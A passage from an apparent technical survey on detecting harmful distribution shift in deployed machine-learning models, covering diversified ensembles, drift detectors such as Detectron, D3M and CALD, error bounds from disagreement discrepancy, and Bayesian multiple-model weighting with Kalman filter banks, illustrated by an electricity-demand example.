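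After training, the operator obtains labels for the few inputs on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on pictures in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land, then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background, out of four, where it was lowest. DivDis reached 82%, compared with 35% for an ordinary two-member ensemble. Using the same labelling step to choose the better member of an ordinary ensemble gave 36%, so nearly all the gain came from how DivDis trains its heads.

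### The need for unlabelled data

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that the performance of D-BAT and DivDis depends heavily on the unlabelled data. Suppose the first member classifies birds by their background, and the operator wants a second that looks at the bird itself. The second member should disagree with the first wherever a bird is on the wrong background. D-BAT rewards disagreement on all the unlabelled pictures, so it suits data in which every background is wrong, while DivDis rewards disagreement on half of them, so it suits data in which half the backgrounds are wrong. In tests on paired images, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the data did not suit the method. An operator without labels will often not know which case applies.

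The best architecture also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues constructed an experiment to show this. D-BAT was 89% accurate with a simple fully connected network and 57% accurate with a ResNet-18. When they changed only the unlabelled data, the accuracies were 55% and 77%, respectively.

Increasing the number of members from two to five made no meaningful difference on the bird pictures or on a set of household objects. Diversity also does not guarantee that any member is right. Suppose the correct answer to each of two inputs is 1, and three members answer 0 and 0, 0 and 1, and 1 and 0. No two members agree on more than one input, but none gets more than half right. Benoit and colleagues prove that this can happen even with almost twice as many members as inputs. These three members would still be useful for monitoring, because they disagree on both inputs.

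Some methods need no specially collected data. Mehrtens and colleagues train ensemble members to differ on images of random noise. In an ensemble of five separately trained networks, this raised accuracy on the most heavily corrupted images from 54.3% to 57.9% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.3 points.

Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED), from Rubinstein and colleagues, uses the labelled training data both to fit the members and to encourage them to disagree on hard examples. Each example's disagreement is weighted by its loss divided by the square of the average loss in its batch. Early in training, when the average loss might be 2, an example with a loss of 4 has a weight of 1. Later, when the average is 0.5, an example with a loss of 1 has a weight of 4. Disagreement therefore matters more once the ensemble's losses show more reliably which examples are hard. To save computation,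 SED compares one random pair of members per batch and trains only the last layers of the network.

SED made the members far more diverse, and the strength of the disagreement loss was critical. With five members, the version that was best at detecting unfamiliar kinds of object gave an average of 1.4 different answers to each ordinary image and more than 4 to each image of an unfamiliar object. It was 83% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 85% for a single model. The version that was best at detecting corrupted images gave five different answers to nearly every image, including the ordinary ones, and its accuracy was 1%. It could detect corruption only through small differences in the members' probabilities. An operator could run such an ensemble alongside the deployed model but could not use it for predictions. *Structured Basis Function Networks* (Rodriguez Dominguez, Shahzad and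 Hong, 2025) also cites evidence that naively promoting diversity in large networks can reduce accuracy.

Hard training examples also can't replace data from new conditions. If the utility's winter records had no noise, every member would fit them exactly and there would be no hard days to disagree on. With noise, the hard days would just be the noisiest ones, and disagreement about them might be unrelated to summer conditions.

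### Length of memory

With the methods so far, all the members can agree on a wrong prediction after a concept shift. After the switch to heat pumps, a 5 °C day needs 95 units, but the line, the floor and the V-shape all still predict 80 because each was fitted to the old relation. Training members on data from different periods can reveal such a shift once outcomes arrive.

*Paired Learners for Concept Drift* (Bach and Maloof, 2008) describes a method that pairs a stable learner, which uses all of its experience, with a reactive learner, which uses only a short recent window. The method compares their accuracy over that window and replaces the stable learner when the reactive one has done sufficiently better.

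Suppose the utility has 1,000 days of old data and refits only the intercept of its line. Two weeks after the change, the stable line has moved only 0.2 of a unit, out of the 15 it needs to move, while the reactive line, fitted to the last 14 days, has moved all 15. When nothing has changed, the short window makes the reactive line's estimate noisier. With daily noise of one unit, its intercept has a standard error of 0.27, compared with 0.03 for the stable line. The method therefore uses the stable learner for predictions and the reactive one only to detect change.

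Bach and Maloof tested the pair on two synthetic problems and on meeting scheduling, electricity prices and malware detection. The pair did as well as or better than three larger ensemble methods that needed more time and memory. Tahmasbi and Jothimurugesan extended the approach with a very sensitive detector that puts the system into a temporary reactive state. In that state, the system can dismiss most false alarms before committing to a new model.

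Comparing learners with different memories can also hint at structural mismatch. If both learners fit straight lines, the reactive one will predict better in early summer and again in autumn. A stable learner that needs replacing at the same times every year probably has the wrong form.

Minku and Yao's *DDD* (Diversity for Dealing with Drifts) combines old and new ensembles with different amounts of diversity. It controls diversity through a version of bagging for data that arrive one case at a time. Each member trains on each new case K times, where K is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean λ. A member skips 37% of cases when λ = 1 and 90% when λ = 0.1, so at the lower value the members have little training data in common and differ more.

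They measure the result with Yule's Q statistic. For two members,

Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₀₁N₁₀) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₀₁N₁₀),

where N₁₁ counts the cases that both get right, N₀₀ those that both get wrong, and N₀₁ and N₁₀ those that only one gets right. Suppose two members are each right on 90 of 100 cases. If they are both right on 81 and both wrong on 1, Q is 0, as it would be for independent errors. If they are both right on 88 and both wrong on 8, Q is 0.99.

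The earlier paper *The Impact of Diversity on On-line Ensemble Learning*, by Minku, White and Yao, found that high diversity reduces the initial rise in error after a drift but does not speed up the later recovery. DDD therefore maintains one low-diversity and one high-diversity ensemble. When a separate detector raises an alarm, DDD keeps both and starts two new ones. It also switches the old high-diversity ensemble to low-diversity training, so that its members start learning from most of the new cases.

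Minku and Yao tested these strategies on six artificial problems, each with nine drifts of varying severity and speed. The old high-diversity ensemble, once switched, was usually the most accurate of the four. Its members had probably learned enough of the old relation to be useful, but not so much that they were slow to change. DDD was usually at least as accurate as a method that discards its model after each confirmed alarm, both on the artificial problems and on real data about electricity prices, network intrusions and credit cards. Its advantage was clearest when the alarm was false, because DDD could go on using the old ensembles.

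## Disagreement between members when outcomes are unknown

Learners with different memories reveal a concept shift only once outcomes arrive. Until then, a monitor can compare the members' predictions, which are available as soon as the inputs arrive. The usual measure is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two models give different predictions. It suits classifiers best, because two numerical predictions nearly always differ a little and engineers would first have to choose how large a difference counts as disagreement.

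### The disagreement test

Suppose the utility has to decide each morning whether to start a reserve plant, which it needs when demand exceeds 50 units. The deployed line (100 − 4T) and the V-shape lead to the same decision on every day up to 19.5 °C. On warmer days they always disagree, because the V-shape predicts more than 50 units and the line predicts far fewer. True demand passes 50 units at about 24.7 °C.

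| Week at | KS result on temperature | Disagreement rate | Decision from the deployed line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 °C | 1 | 0% | right |
| 18 °C | 1 | 0% | right |
| 22 °C | 1 | 100% | right |
| 28 °C | 1 | 100% | wrong |

The week at 18 °C was harmful for predicting demand but is benign for this decision, and the disagreement rate is zero. The week at 22 °C would cause a needless alarm.

Real classifiers usually disagree on a few familiar inputs too, so a monitor needs a threshold. The standard test has three steps:

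1. Draw many batches of a fixed size from familiar data that the models did not train on, and compute the disagreement rate in each.
2. Take a high quantile of these rates, such as the 95th percentile, as the threshold.
3. Compute the rate for each new batch of the same size, and raise an alarm if it exceeds the threshold.

Suppose two classifiers disagree on 4% of familiar inputs and on 16% of inputs after a shift, and the alarm threshold is set so that at most about one batch in twenty causes an alarm when nothing has changed. With batches of 50, an alarm at five or more disagreements has a false-alarm rate of 5% and detects the shift 92% of the time. With batches of 10, the threshold has to be three disagreements to stay within the limit, and the alarm detects the shift only 21% of the time.

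### Why disagreement can track harm

When two classifiers give different answers to the same input, at least one is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of a batch, their error rates must add up to at least 20%. Tests on the inputs alone provide no such bound. But disagreement doesn't show which member is wrong, as in the week at 22 °C, and members that agree can all be wrong, as they were after the switch to heat pumps.

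Nguyen and colleagues call a shift deteriorating if some model does about as well as the deployed one on the old data but disagrees with it more on the new data. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed and the model class includes that relation, every harmful shift meets this definition, because the true relation is itself such a model.

The converse result, that a deteriorating shift is harmful, is much weaker. Its proof requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs. The inputs on which two fixed models disagree are one such set, so the disagreement rate can never rise by more than the distance, and no real shift meets the condition. An alarm therefore means that the old data no longer determine which answer is right, but it does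 not prove that the deployed model's answer is wrong.

The result also depends on which models may serve as the alternative. If any function is allowed, the alternative can contradict the deployed model on every unfamiliar input, as D-BAT's second member can, so the test is no better than an input test. If only straight lines are allowed and the utility's records have no noise, only the deployed line fits them, so the test can never raise an alarm.

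### Training critics on the new batch

Simplicity bias often makes separately trained networks agree even on unfamiliar data. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, therefore train new members specifically to contradict the deployed model on the batch under test. These members are called critics, and the method is called Detectron. It works as follows:

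1. Split the old labelled data into a training set, a validation set and a held-out set.
2. Train a critic of the same type as the deployed model to predict the known outcomes in the training set and to contradict the deployed model on the new batch. Stop early if its performance on the validation set falls by more than 5%.
3. Remove the inputs on which the critic disagrees with the deployed model, and train another critic on the rest. Continue until there are five critics or no inputs are left.
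4. Compute the disagreement rate, which here is the share of the batch on which at least one critic disagreed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on 100 batches of the same size from the held-out set, and raise an alarm if the new batch's rate exceeds the 95th percentile of these rates. (An operator can do this calibration before deployment.)

The critic minimises A + λD. A is the sum of −log p(y) over the training set, where p(y) is the probability the critic gives the correct class y. For each input in the new batch, D adds the average of −log p(c) over the classes c that the deployed model did not choose. This average is smallest when the critic spreads its probability evenly over those classes.

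Ginsberg and colleagues set the weight λ to 1/(n + 1), where n is the batch size. With 50 inputs, a model that contradicts the deployed model on all of them gets 50/51 of a point, less than the one point it gets for answering a single old case correctly. This comparison treats each answer as either right or wrong, so it holds only roughly for the logarithmic losses.

The comparison with held-out batches is necessary because a flexible critic can learn to disagree with the deployed model on almost any input. Critics that were trained for too long disagreed with it on nearly every input, old or new. A shift can still be detected because disagreement is easier to learn on unfamiliar inputs.

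A second version of Detectron uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. For each input, it averages the probabilities from the deployed model and the critics and computes the entropy of the average. It then uses a KS test to compare the entropies for the new batch with those for held-out data.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested both versions on three shifts that made the deployed model perform worse. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of photographs made to closely match an older ten-class benchmark. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals. In UCI Heart Disease, the old data came from patients in Cleveland and Hungary, and the new data from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. The table gives detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

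| Method | Camelyon17, 10 inputs | Camelyon17, 50 inputs | UCI Heart, 10 inputs | UCI Heart, 50 inputs | CIFAR-10.1, 10 inputs | CIFAR-10.1, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Detectron, entropy | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
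| Classifier two-sample test | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The difference was greatest on Camelyon17. With ten tissue images, an ordinary deep ensemble had a detection rate of at most 0.14, so having several members helped little until some were trained to disagree on the new batch. On the heart data with 50 patients, a classifier two-sample test had a detection rate of 0.98, compared with 0.82 for Detectron's disagreement-rate version and 1.00 for its entropy version. Detectron and the classifier test used boosted trees on the heart data, while the deep ensembles used neural networks, so part of the gap between the ensembles and the other two methods may come from the type of model.

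All three shifts were harmful, so these results cannot show how Detectron responds to benign ones. There is some indirect evidence that its response depends on how harmful a shift is. As Ginsberg and colleagues added critics on the CIFAR data, the deployed model's accuracy rose on the inputs where every critic agreed with it, so the critics had mostly disagreed with it on inputs it got wrong.

Detectron needs the old training data for as long as the model is in use, and it must train new critics for every batch. Training five critics for CIFAR took under two minutes on one GPU, which is fast enough for a weekly check but too slow for a check every second. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (Saragih, Cao and Balaji, 2025) explores a way to avoid this training by using a generative model to produce the neural networks' weights directly. It reports better detection of harmful covariate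 shift than the closest comparable method.

### Sampling alternatives without retraining

D3M, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, needs neither the training data nor any retraining in use, which also makes it light enough for small devices. The deployed network has a Bayesian last layer. For each input, this layer produces a normal distribution over the scores of the classes, where an ordinary layer would produce a single score for each. The deployed model's answer is the class with the highest average probability. The operator calibrates the monitor before deployment:

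1. Draw a batch of familiar inputs that the model did not train on.
2. For each input, draw 5,000 sets of class scores, convert each set into probabilities, and draw a label at random from them. The first label for every input makes up one alternative set of answers to the batch, the second label another, and so on.
3. Compute the disagreement rate between each alternative and the deployed model, and keep the maximum.
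4. Repeat this for 1,000 batches, and take a high quantile of the maxima as the threshold.

In use, the monitor applies steps 2 and 3 to each new batch and raises an alarm if the maximum reaches the threshold.

The maximum is meant to approximate what the strongest critic could achieve. But the published procedure draws the scores for each input separately, so an alternative is not one model applied to the whole batch. In most of the experiments, the chance that a drawn label differs from the deployed answer is one minus the model's confidence in that answer. On Camelyon17, an extra setting makes the labels more varied. With ten inputs, the maximum is usually four disagreements if the model is 95% confident in each answer, and seven if it is 80% confident. D3M is therefore close to a monitor of one model's confidence, and it can miss a shift that makes the model wrong without making it less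 confident.

On Camelyon17, D3M's detection rate was 0.89 with 10 images and 0.99 with 50. On the heart data, it was 0.38 with 10 patients, 0.25 with 20 and 0.69 with 50. The drop between 10 and 20 patients is probably noise, because the results varied widely between runs. With 50 patients, the standard deviation over ten runs was 0.33, so an operator could train the same monitor twice and get one that detects nearly every shifted batch and another that misses most of them. With 200 patients, the rate was 0.99, with almost no variation between runs.

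These numbers overstate D3M's performance relative to Detectron's. Nguyen and colleagues allowed D3M a false-alarm rate of 10%, while the results they list for other methods match those that Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly for high detection rates on the shifted data, and counted only runs whose false-alarm rate on familiar data was below 10%. An operator could check the false-alarm rate before deployment, but could not tune the settings on a shift that has not happened yet.

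The hospital admissions data are better evidence about harm because they include a benign shift over time. D3M raised few alarms at this shift, fewer than the other methods, and detected the harmful change in patients' ages about as well as the best of them.

Comparing maxima can hide a real change. Suppose one alternative disagrees with the deployed model on 15% of the old inputs, and another disagrees on 2% of the old inputs but 12% of the new ones. The second alternative indicates a shift, but the maximum has fallen from 15% to 12%, so there is no alarm. Nguyen and colleagues prove that more data would not help in such a case. A more accurate deployed model would help, because if it and all the permitted alternatives are wrong on at most 1% of old inputs, none of the alternatives can disagree with it on more than 2% of them. Any disagreement rate above 2% on the new inputs would then exceed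 the old maximum.

### From disagreement to an error bound

An alarm does not tell the operator how bad the errors might be. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a critic to put an upper bound on the deployed model's error rate. The disagreement discrepancy of two models is their disagreement rate on new inputs minus their disagreement rate on old ones. A model's disagreement with the true relation is its error, so

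new error = old error + discrepancy(deployed model, true relation).

The true relation is unknown on the new inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with a critic that they train to make the discrepancy as large as possible, and assume that the true relation's discrepancy is no larger. With a margin for sampling error, the bound is

new error ≤ old error + discrepancy(deployed model, critic) + √[(n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm)],

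where n and m are the numbers of old and new cases and δ is the permitted probability that sampling error breaks the bound. Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 5% of old cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old inputs and 20% of new ones. With 1,000 cases of each kind and δ = 1%, the bound is 5% + 18% + 10.7%, or about 34%.

The assumption is plausible because the critic is trained to contradict the deployed model, whereas the true relation is not selected to do so. The assumption can still fail if the critic is too simple. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics that take either the deployed network's internal features or its output scores as input.

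The discrepancy also helps explain why disagreement is less sensitive to benign shifts than input tests are. Suppose a rule labels an input new when the critic and the deployed model disagree on it, and old when they agree. In the example, this rule would be right 59% of the time on an equal mixture of old and new inputs. It is a kind of classifier two-sample test, but it can only use differences that change a model's answer.

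Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets. For networks with ordinary training, the bound computed from output scores held for 98.9% of the shifts and was 15 percentage points away from the true error on average. Critics with access to all the features gave a bound that always held but was 28 points away. The most accurate of the confidence-based estimates was only 6.7 points away on average, but it underestimated the error in 70% of cases. A low bound is good evidence that a shift is benign, but a high bound is weaker evidence of harm because the critic may disagree with the network more often than the network is wrong.

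The bound is less reliable for networks trained to remove differences between old and new inputs from their internal features. A linear critic underestimates the discrepancy when few of these differences remain. For these networks, the bound computed from output scores held for only 75% of shifts.

Another difficulty arises when the old and new inputs overlap. If the utility's new batch includes some 12 °C days, the critic's loss rewards both agreeing and disagreeing with the deployed model at 12 °C. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, found that this conflict produces critics that disagree more than necessary, which makes the bound too pessimistic. They train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and multiply each new input's disagreement loss by the classifier's estimated probability that the input is new. Disagreement on familiar inputs then counts for little, and in their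 tests the bounds became tighter while remaining reliable. The method assumes that the deployed model makes no more errors in the overlap than before, which would be false after the switch to heat pumps.

### A flaw in the training losses

A disagreement rate counts differing answers, so it changes in jumps and gradient-based training cannot maximise it directly. Critics instead train on smooth substitutes called surrogate losses. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, December 2025) proves that the surrogate losses of Ginsberg and colleagues and of Rosenfeld and Garg are inconsistent for more than two classes, meaning that minimising them can fail to maximise the discrepancy even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible critic.

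With more than two classes, Detectron's loss can make a critic agree with the deployed model on inputs where it should disagree. Suppose there are five classes, and a certain kind of input is twice as common in the new data as in the old. The deployed model always assigns it to class 1. A critic that disagrees on these inputs gains twice as much on the new data as it loses on the old, so it should disagree. But if both datasets have equal weight, Detectron's loss is lowest when the critic gives class 1 a probability of 1/3 and each other class 1/6. Class 1 is still the most probable, so the critic agrees with the deployed model. With only two classes, the other class would get 2/3 and the critic would disagree.

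With K classes, Detectron's loss fails in this way on inputs that are between 1/(K − 1) and 1 times as frequent in the old data as in the new. The lower limit is 0.25 with five classes. For Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, the lower limit is K/(2K − 2), or 0.625 with five classes, so it fails on fewer inputs.

Marchant and colleagues propose the disagreement loss −log(1 − p), where p is the critic's probability for the deployed model's answer. Unlike Detectron's loss, it does not push the critic to spread the remaining probability evenly. They give a proof that it is consistent for any number of classes, but the example above contradicts this. There, the new loss is also lowest when class 1 has a probability of 1/3, and it does not depend on how the other four classes share the remaining 2/3. The critic disagrees if one of them gets more than 1/3, but still agrees if each gets 1/6. The new loss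 therefore makes the right result possible, which Detectron's loss did not, but does not guarantee it.

It works better in practice. Marchant and colleagues compared it with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss on 130 combinations of shift and model, and it found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. This matters because a critic that misses part of the discrepancy produces a bound that looks tight but may be false. With either loss, though, the bound failed more often than the permitted rate when that rate was small.

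They also put the new loss into Detectron and ran it on the heart data with all five levels of disease severity. Detectron's score for separating shifted from unshifted batches rose from 0.82 to 0.91 with 10 patients and from 0.91 to 0.98 with 20, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The flaw does not affect Detectron's original results on Camelyon17 and the heart data, since both tasks had only two classes.

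### Neural networks and trees in data streams

In a fast data stream, the members keep learning, so a reference from before deployment goes out of date. Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*, compare two neighbouring parts of the stream instead. Their method is for tasks with two classes:

1. Split the latest batch into two consecutive windows, Q and R.
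2. Label both windows with the ensemble's own answers, then flip labels arbitrarily for each member.
3. Make two copies of the ensemble, and train one on the flipped labels for Q and the other on those for R.
4. In each copy, compute the disagreement rate for every pair of members.
5. Compare the two collections of rates with a KS test, and raise an alarm if they differ significantly.

If both windows come from the same conditions, the false labels should affect the members in similar ways. The ensembles had 100 members, which gives 4,950 pairs. The KS test requires independent rates, but these rates are far from independent because each member belongs to 99 pairs. The test's nominal significance level therefore does not reliably indicate its real false-alarm rate.

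Sá Neves and colleagues tested the method on artificial data streams, each with 90,000 observations and five changes. One version used small neural networks as members, and the other used decision trees that grow as data arrive. The table compares both versions with HDDM_A, which monitors errors and so needs outcomes, and IBDD, which uses only the input data. It covers one stream from each of two generators and gives the average detection delay in observations, with the number of false alarms in brackets.

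| Detector | SEA, abrupt changes | SEA, gradual changes | Hyperplane, abrupt changes | Hyperplane, gradual changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, neural networks | 365 (1) | 843 (3) | 490 (0) | 2,187 (1) |
| Disagreement, trees | 2,025 (0) | 1,167 (4) | 2,000 (18) | 2,467 (2) |
| HDDM_A, with outcomes | 71 (0) | 1,648 (0) | 61 (2) | 1,710 (0) |
| IBDD, data only | 86 (113) | 254 (39) | 64 (108) | 232 (31) |

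IBDD's short delays are of little use, because on these streams it raised between 31 and 113 false alarms for five real changes. Over ten streams with abrupt changes, HDDM_A had an average delay of 301 observations and 2.5 false alarms per stream, while disagreement between neural networks had an average delay of 907 observations and 1.4 false alarms. HDDM_A was faster on nine of the ten. When the changes were gradual, HDDM_A was faster on only four streams, with an average delay of 2,281 observations and 1.1 false alarms, compared with 1,628 and 2.4 for disagreement. A gradual change raises the error rate slowly, which probably explains why HDDM_A's access to outcomes helped less.

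The tree ensembles were usually slower than the neural networks and often raised more false alarms. Sá Neves and colleagues attribute this to how the trees learn. The trees grow by adding branches and rarely revise old ones, so a few false labels hardly change them. If a branch holds 1,000 cases of one class, 50 flipped labels won't change its prediction. Trees can still make good critics in other settings. Detectron used boosted trees as critics for the heart data, and these train on a whole dataset at once.

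The changes in the SEA streams move the boundary between the classes. The detector uses only the ensemble's labels, but the members' training intensifies when their current error is high, and measuring that error requires outcomes. The neural networks' success therefore does not show that disagreement can detect a pure concept shift without outcomes.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model takes a labelled table as part of its input and predicts the outcomes of new rows in a single pass, without training on the task. Training a second copy to act as a critic would be prohibitively expensive. *When to Trust a PFN*, from November 2026, introduces a test called CALD that briefly turns the model into its own critic:

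1. Set aside some familiar cases with known outcomes, called the anchor.
2. Record the model's answers on a batch of new inputs.
3. Train only the decoder, the last part of the model, for 50 steps. The loss rewards it for correct answers on the anchor and for contradicting its own recorded answers on the batch.
4. Measure the loss on the anchor, then restore the original decoder.

The operator first measures the anchor loss for each of 50 familiar batches and sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of these losses. A new batch triggers an alarm if its anchor loss is below the threshold.

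CALD raises an alarm when the loss is low. If the batch is familiar, its inputs resemble the anchor, so learning to contradict the old answers on the batch damages the answers on the anchor, and the anchor loss stays high. If the batch is very different, the decoder can contradict its old answers there and still preserve its answers on the anchor. CALD therefore measures how easily the model can learn to contradict its old answers, and never uses the disagreement rate.

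The study tested CALD on two foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN, using seven harmful and seven benign shifts, in batches of 128 cases. The table shows the results averaged over the seven shifts of each kind.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | No alarm on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD, TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD, TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Confidence | 95% | 45% |
| Kernel two-sample test | 94% | 17% |

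CALD was much less likely than the kernel test to raise an alarm on benign shifts, but its advantage over plain confidence was modest and depended on the foundation model. On the hospital readmission and bank marketing data, both versions raised an alarm in at least 92% of trials, even though the models lost little or no accuracy. According to the study, the alarms from such a test cannot match harm exactly, because the anchor loss also responds to shifts within the region where the model is right.

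CALD's guarantees also do not cover all of its results. With 50 calibration batches, the false-alarm rate on unchanged data is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%, provided the operator fixes all the settings in advance. The main experiments used a learning rate chosen using known shifted data, so the guarantee does not cover them, although a fixed learning rate gave similar detection on average. The proof that a shift lowers the anchor loss applies only to extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where it was checked. On nine of the ten, the two training goals still conflicted less on shifted batches, as the explanation predicts.

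## Competition between members when outcomes are observed

When members disagree, at least one is wrong, and an observed outcome can show which. On a day at 18 °C, the line predicts a demand of 28, the floor 36 and the V-shape 44. If the meters then show 36, the floor looks better than the other two. Multiple-model estimation updates a weight for each member after each such comparison.

### How the weights change

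Each member has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each member must also give a probability for every possible outcome, since a single predicted number is not enough. When the outcome arrives, the system multiplies each weight by the probability that the member gave to that outcome, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again:

new wᵢ = wᵢ pᵢ(y) / Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(y).

Here y is the outcome, and pᵢ(y) is the probability member i assigned to it, or the probability density if the outcome is numerical. This formula is Bayes' rule. If exactly one member is right and the starting weights are reasonable, each weight is the probability that its member is right.

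Suppose daily demand has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 units, and every member's model includes this noise. A member with residual e gives the outcome a density proportional to exp(−e²/50). On the 18 °C day, the floor's residual is 0 and the others miss by 8 units, so the outcome is about 3.6 times (e^(64/50)) as probable under the floor as under either rival. If the three members start with equal weights, the floor's weight rises to 64% after that day and to 87% after a second day like it. The weights don't change on days up to 16 °C, because all three members make the same predictions on those days.

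Kjellqvist (2024), in *Minimax Performance Limits for Multiple-Model Estimation*, traces the method to work by Magill in 1965. Economists and machine-learning researchers later developed related ideas under the names model averaging and ensemble learning.

### Banks of Kalman filters

The classic members are Kalman filters, which track a hidden state, such as the position and speed of an aircraft, from noisy measurements. At each step, a filter predicts the next measurement and the variance S of its prediction error, then uses the actual measurement to correct its estimate of the state. A bank runs one filter for each candidate model. If a filter's prediction error is e, its density for the measurement is exp(−e²/2S)/√(2πS), so predicting a needlessly large variance lowers the density.

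Kjellqvist and Rantzer (2022), in *Minimax Adaptive Estimation for Finite Sets of Linear Systems*, give an example in which a hidden number either keeps its sign at each step or flips it, with noise of variance 1 in both the movement and the measurement. They simulated the version that keeps its sign and ran one filter for each model. After five measurements, the squared errors, each divided by S, the error variance predicted by the filter, added up to 3.56 for the right model and 8.11 for the wrong one. Both filters have the same S, so the evidence favours the right model by e^((8.11 − 3.56)/2), or about 10 to 1. (The formula printed in the paper omits the division by 2 and would give 95 to 1.) A correct model would reach a total of 8.11 or more about 15% of the time, so the wrong model looks acceptable until it is compared with the right one.

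With enough data, the weight of the true model tends to 1 if the measurements can distinguish the models. They can't in one of Kjellqvist's examples, where two models have the same dynamics but sensors of opposite sign. Any measurements that fit a state under one model fit the mirror image of that state equally well under the other.

Pourbabaee, Meskin and Khorasani (2015), in *Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Identification Using Multiple Model-based Hybrid Kalman Filter*, applied the method to faulty sensors in a simulated jet engine. A single linear model cannot describe an engine at every speed and altitude, so they built linear models at several operating points and used the weights to blend them as the engine moved between those points.

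### Regimes that switch

The basic rule assumes that the same member is always right, so it adapts slowly after a change. Suppose the utility prepares for heat pumps by adding the member 115 − 4T to the old line, 100 − 4T. Before the change, a typical cold day multiplies the odds in favour of the old line by e^(15²/50), or about 90. After 30 such days, the new member's weight is about 10⁻⁵⁹. If households then switch to heat pumps, evidence for the new member accumulates at the same rate, so it needs another 30 days to match the old line's weight.

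The standard remedy adds a step before each update. If pᵢⱼ is the assumed probability that the true regime changes from i to j in one step, member j starts the day with weight Σᵢ pᵢⱼ wᵢ. If the utility assumes a 1% chance of a switch each day, the new member starts every day with a weight of at least 1%. After the change, typical outcomes raise its weight to 48% on the first day and 99% on the second.

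*Simultaneous Mode, Input and State Estimation for Switched Linear Stochastic Systems* (Yong, Zhu and Frazzoli, 2016) applies this approach to an autonomous car that must work out whether another driver at an intersection is inattentive, malicious or cautious. The exact calculation is impractical because N regimes have Nᵏ possible histories after k steps. The paper therefore adapts the interacting multiple-model algorithm (Blom and Bar-Shalom, 1988), which keeps only N filters and blends their state estimates before each step. A simpler alternative is to set a fixed minimum for every weight. The operator may also need to restart the losing filters from the leading filter's state, because the errors of a filter with the wrong model can grow without limit.

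Yong and colleagues show that badly chosen switching probabilities can make the weights settle on a wrong member even when the right one is in the bank.

### When no member is right

Above 20 °C, none of the utility's three original members is right. Suppose demand on a 30 °C day is exactly its expected value of 66. The V-shape predicts 92 and the floor predicts 36, so the outcome favours the V-shape by e^((30² − 26²)/50), or about 88 to 1. Starting from equal weights, the V-shape's weight rises to 99%, but its squared error is 676, 27 times the 25 expected from noise alone.

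The next day is 25 °C, and demand is 51. The weighted forecast is 72, almost entirely from the V-shape. A simple average of the three members would have been closer. The floor predicts 36, so this outcome favours the floor by e^((21² − 15²)/50), or about 75 to 1. The weights are now 54% for the V-shape and 46% for the floor, which looks like an ordinary near-tie between two plausible members, even though both missed badly.

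These two days contain two signs of structural mismatch:

- The best member fails an absolute test of fit, which compares its errors with the noise it predicts and ignores the other members.
- The favourite changes with conditions. Above 20 °C, the floor misses by 3(T − 20) and the V-shape by T − 4. The two misses are equal at 28 °C, so the evidence favours the floor on cooler days and the V-shape on hotter ones. A member that was right would be the favourite, on average, wherever the predictions differ.

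The weights alone cannot reveal the problem, because they gather on the closest wrong model. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, the average of the logarithm of the true probability of an outcome divided by the member's probability for it. With normal noise of the right size, D is the member's squared bias divided by twice the noise variance. At 30 °C it is 13.5 for the V-shape and 18 for the floor. Under the basic rule, the ratio of the weights of members i and j after k steps is roughly

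exp[k(Dⱼ − Dᵢ)].

Yong and colleagues prove that if the errors behave consistently over time and one member is strictly closest, its weight converges to 1 even when no member is right. A weight of 99.9% therefore means only that the other members are worse.

Which member is closest depends on the mix of conditions. In a summer with 60 days at 25 °C and 40 at 30 °C, the average evidence favours the floor, and if the shares are reversed it favours the V-shape. Convergence can also be slow. On a 30 °C day, the point halfway between the two predictions is 64, just 2 units below the expected demand, so noise makes the floor fit better 34% of the time. Even after all 100 days of that first summer, there is a 19% chance that the V-shape is ahead, and whichever member leads will usually have a weight close to 1.

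An operator should therefore check whether the member favoured by the evidence changes over many days. About 17 days at 30 °C give a 95% chance that their combined evidence favours the V-shape.

### The absolute test of fit

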